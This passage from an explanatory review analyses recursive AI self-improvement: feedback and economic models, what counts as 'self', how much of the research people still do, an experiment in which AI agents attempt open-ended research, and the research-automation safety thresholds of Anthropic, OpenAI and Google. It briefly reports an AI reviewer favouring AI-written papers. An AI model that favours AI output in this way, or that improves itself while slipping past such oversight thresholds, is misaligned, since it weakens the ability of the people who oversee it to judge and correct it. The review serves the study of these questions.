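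After three rounds, only 6 points separate a process whose gains will shrink from one whose gains will grow, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. Fast early progress also doesn't imply a high r. A process with a first gain of 40 and an r of 0.5 gains 70 points in three rounds but never passes 80 in total. The process in the last row overtakes it in the seventh round.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches similar conclusions with a more general model, which compares how strong the feedback is with how quickly progress gets harder. A research system can start to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible. More productive researchers can also speed up progress without changing whether it sustains itself, much as increasing g doesn't change r.

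The model also covers several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose that a 10-point gain at either of two laboratories leads to another 6 points there and, through published methods, 5 points at the other. Each laboratory alone would have an r of 0.6 and could not sustain its progress. But if both gain 10 points, both gain 11 in the next round. An evaluator who studied only one laboratory would miss this combined effect.

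The measurement scale also affects r. Scores capped at 100% must eventually level off, so even an accelerating system will appear to have an r below 1 on a nearly solved benchmark.

### The economic model

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI research as a whole. It starts with *algorithmic efficiency*, which rises when developers need less training compute to reach a given level of capability. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms.

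The strength of each link is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%. Elasticities multiply along a loop and add up across loops. Progress accelerates by itself, with no growth in human labor or computing power, if

a + b × c > 1.

Here a is the effect of existing efficiency on the rate of new discoveries, b is the effect of AI capabilities on that rate, and c is the effect of efficiency on capabilities. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a alone has been well below 1, because ideas get harder to find.

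A total below 1 has a milder effect here than in the sum of gains above. If the total is 0.8, doubling efficiency makes discoveries arrive 1.74 times as fast. Efficiency then keeps growing indefinitely, but by a smaller percentage each year.

To compare the condition with data, the economists rearrange it as

(growth of efficiency / growth of research effort) × e × 6.5 > 1,

where both growth rates are logarithmic and e is roughly the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 6.5 comes from past models, for which doubling the training compute added about 4.5 points. The economists assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the first factor is 1. Each additional index point then has to raise research effort by about 15%.

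They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per index point. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift from AI, and Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 index points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's benefit to engineers was still doubtful. A fourfold uplift spread over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes people's work, which is only part of research effort. If labor has an exponent of 0.55, as in Tadepalli's argument about Anthropic, the same uplift raises research effort by only about 5% per point.

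On these numbers, the feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration, but a recent change may not show up in an average over 16 points. If uplift doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the recent rate would be 19% per point, above the threshold. The economists think the rate is probably rising.

### Which quantities are poorly measured

Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a note also titled *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, say the effect of AI capabilities on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link. The full paper has almost no direct evidence for e, since studies of AI uplift rarely report how much more capable one model was than another. A trial that randomly assigned researchers to successive models would help provide this evidence.

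Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows vary enough to reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates for the whole process of building a model that range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. With tenfold growth and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, which is below their estimate of 9%.

Research effort may also be growing faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally rose 100-fold in six months. But no laboratory has published how much of its research budget goes to running such models.

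That missing figure would allow a different estimate of e. If a laboratory divides its research budget efficiently, e equals the share spent on running AI multiplied by the value of a more capable model relative to more copies of the old one. Older studies estimate that relative value at between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, the laboratory would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI to reach the 15% threshold.

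It is also unclear how well labor can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this from data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

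Even a correct estimate might not hold for long. Suppose training has two stages that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient would lower total compute to 55% of what it was, but further improvements to it could never bring the total below 50%. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to a robot that helps harvest apples but picks only the low-hanging fruit. Early gains from such agents could look like the start of an acceleration and then tail off.

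### Which "self" improves?

Researchers disagree about what "recursive self-improvement" means. According to the economists Whitfill and Cunningham, some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, use the term whenever a model's capabilities help improve models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for a process that needs no people. Whitfill and Cunningham therefore avoid the term in their technical work.

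The dispute behind these definitions is about the word "self". On the narrow view, the system must rewrite itself. This fits the idea of a "seed AI", a term Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized for a program that improves its own design. On the broad view, any research process in which AI builds better AI is enough. Supporters of this view can appeal to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the passage, which does not require the machine to modify itself.

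The narrow view has the advantage of excluding ordinary technological progress. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, and Cunningham and colleagues note that a loose enough definition would cover almost any technology. The narrow view also draws attention to whether improvement would continue without people.

Self-rewriting is a strange requirement for recursive improvement in software. The Darwin Gödel Machine creates a modified child and keeps the parent in its archive, so strictly speaking no agent in it rewrites itself. A laboratory that has Claude train a new network from scratch does much the same thing on a larger scale. If the new network is better at training the next one, progress may accelerate just as much as if Claude had edited its own weights.

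Salvaggio raises a different objection, which applies to both views. AI agents are often copies of a single trained model, and he compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until only noise is left. The Red Queen experiments, in which an AI reviewer favored AI-written papers, support this worry. AlphaZero is a counterexample. It learned chess entirely from games against itself, but the rules determined who won. A closed loop can work if something reliable checks the results, but research often lacks such a check.

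### When AI does the developers' work

The dispute matters more as AI takes over the developers' tasks. At first, people in a laboratory might propose, evaluate, select and apply every change to the next model. The current model might then start writing the code, and later suggest experiments and judge their results. Finally, it might decide which changes go into its successor, while the staff only read its reports.

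At the start, this is developer iteration. By the end, no person chooses the changes, so it no longer is. If we count the whole research process as the system, it now learns autonomously. If we count only the newest model, another system improved it, much as a teacher trains a student. The distinction between developer iteration and autonomous learning still applies, but "developer" must now include AI systems as well as people.

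This story doesn't determine how fast the laboratory progresses. If the model made worse choices than the staff did, progress would slow as autonomy rose. Progress could also speed up while autonomy remained limited. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, although people still made the most important contributions to training.

A small human share can also have a large effect on speed. Suppose people do 10% of the work on each new model, measured by the time it used to take, and AI does the other 90% at s times the old speed. If the steps follow one another, overall progress is

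1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)

times as fast as before. With s at 20, that is 6.9 times, and no AI could push it above 10 as long as people keep their part. Removing the last tenth of human work could then matter more for speed than removing the first half.

Evaluators therefore need to measure total speed and the human share separately. An April 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* classifies human and agent contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another, from August, looks for an acceleration in public records of discoveries in mathematics, cybersecurity and algorithms. Agents could make most of the contributions without speedrun records falling any faster, and discoveries could accelerate with people still in charge.

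A measured human share also doesn't show how much the laboratory needs its people. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish automation from *automatability*, meaning that AI could do the research as well as people at the same cost. A company might keep its researchers out of caution or habit after it no longer needed them.

### Research questions from unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a researcher's work AI could take over. Agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect that data in tables has shifted away from what a model expects. The agents could not look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the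 results, acting as conference reviewers.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the open-source harness OpenClaw and had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers intervened to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable draft.

The original authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did some stages of the research well and others badly:

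| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Forming hypotheses | Similar to the original authors' own early ideas |
| Engineering | Ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem unaided |
| Exploring alternatives | One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5 |
| Choosing evidence | Relied mainly on small, hand-picked or artificial data |
| Responding to criticism | Added caveats and narrowed the claims |
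| Changing course | Gave up the most ambitious aims within ten hours and never started afresh |
| Managing resources | Left more than half of the model budget unspent |

Of the four acts, the agents could propose ideas and carry out experiments, but they were poor at selecting which ideas deserved more work. Evaluation is harder to judge. The AI reviewers they consulted found many of the flaws that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as good.

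After pilot runs failed, the researchers also asked Claude Fable 5 to study the logs and revise the harness. The model gave too much weight to single examples and changed many rules without fixing the underlying problems. This trial was informal, but it bears more directly on recursion than the rejected papers do, because the AI was trying to improve the system that makes the improvements.

A second run on the data-shift question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, had most of the same failures. The model did find a realistic dataset, but it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The similar result makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures.

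Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The original authors had spent months on their work. Some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this. They published the expert reviews so that others can check their interpretation, but withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for one of the two questions because the original paper was not yet public. The study predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so it is weak evidence about what the best agents can do now.

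An October experiment that let the agent choose its own question had a somewhat better result. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent produced five papers with no research input from people beyond one or two sentences that set the area. AI reviewers gave the papers favorable or borderline verdicts for a specialist workshop, but judged them below the standard of a main conference and rated their novelty and generality low. Nobody calibrated these reviewers against human decisions.

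It is also unclear whether AI progress depends on this kind of research. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that much progress may come from improving scores on well-defined measures, which agents already do well. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help optimize algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could therefore speed up the search for better algorithms while remaining poor at open-ended research, though it might then run out of improvements to find that way.

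### What the companies' thresholds measure

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each set thresholds for AI research automation at which they intend to strengthen their safeguards. All three use measures of both autonomy and speed.

| Company | Autonomy | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | Overall AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation |
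| OpenAI, "Critical" level | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google | AI could do the work of any of its AI research teams at a comparable cost | AI use has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, treats the threshold as met if either condition holds. It defines a competitive cost as one within a factor of five. It compares speed with both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that doubling the rate means twice the progress in capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers. If computing power and better algorithms together used to multiply effective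 training compute by 9 each year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 81 each year.

METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to that doubling, so it matters what caused the acceleration. The policy excludes acceleration from more staff or computing power. Tadepalli and METR's defenders disagree about how to count computing power that the company bought because AI had made experiments more valuable, and the policy does not settle this.

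OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 the company described it as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). A model that meets either condition in the table reaches the "Critical" level, at which OpenAI requires safeguards during development even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A lower level, "High", applies when a model helps every OpenAI researcher about as much as a capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024. This level measures AI uplift, so a model could reach it without working autonomously or making overall progress much faster.

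The wording in the table comes from the September 2025 version of Google's framework, which put autonomy and speed into separate levels. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), still has critical levels for machine-learning research. It lets the company use evidence that its own research is accelerating, as well as tests of its models. This is sensible because a test can miss help that a model already provides in daily work.

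The speed conditions differ in strictness. A laboratory whose rate of progress had tripled could meet Anthropic's but not OpenAI's, and Google's has no number. High speed also doesn't prove that improvement is recursive. If AI doubled the pace of research once and the pace then stayed the same, improvement would not be accelerating. Anthropic's policy comes closest to addressing this, because it also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

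The autonomy conditions are hard to apply without an agreed test. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never defines a superhuman research scientist, although AI already outperforms people at some narrow research tasks. It also notes that self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluators. Anthropic plans to have at least one independent outside party review its reports on models that cross its threshold.

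Outsiders who read a system card may not learn that a model helped with AI development, even when the company has announced it elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the model's 81-page system card.
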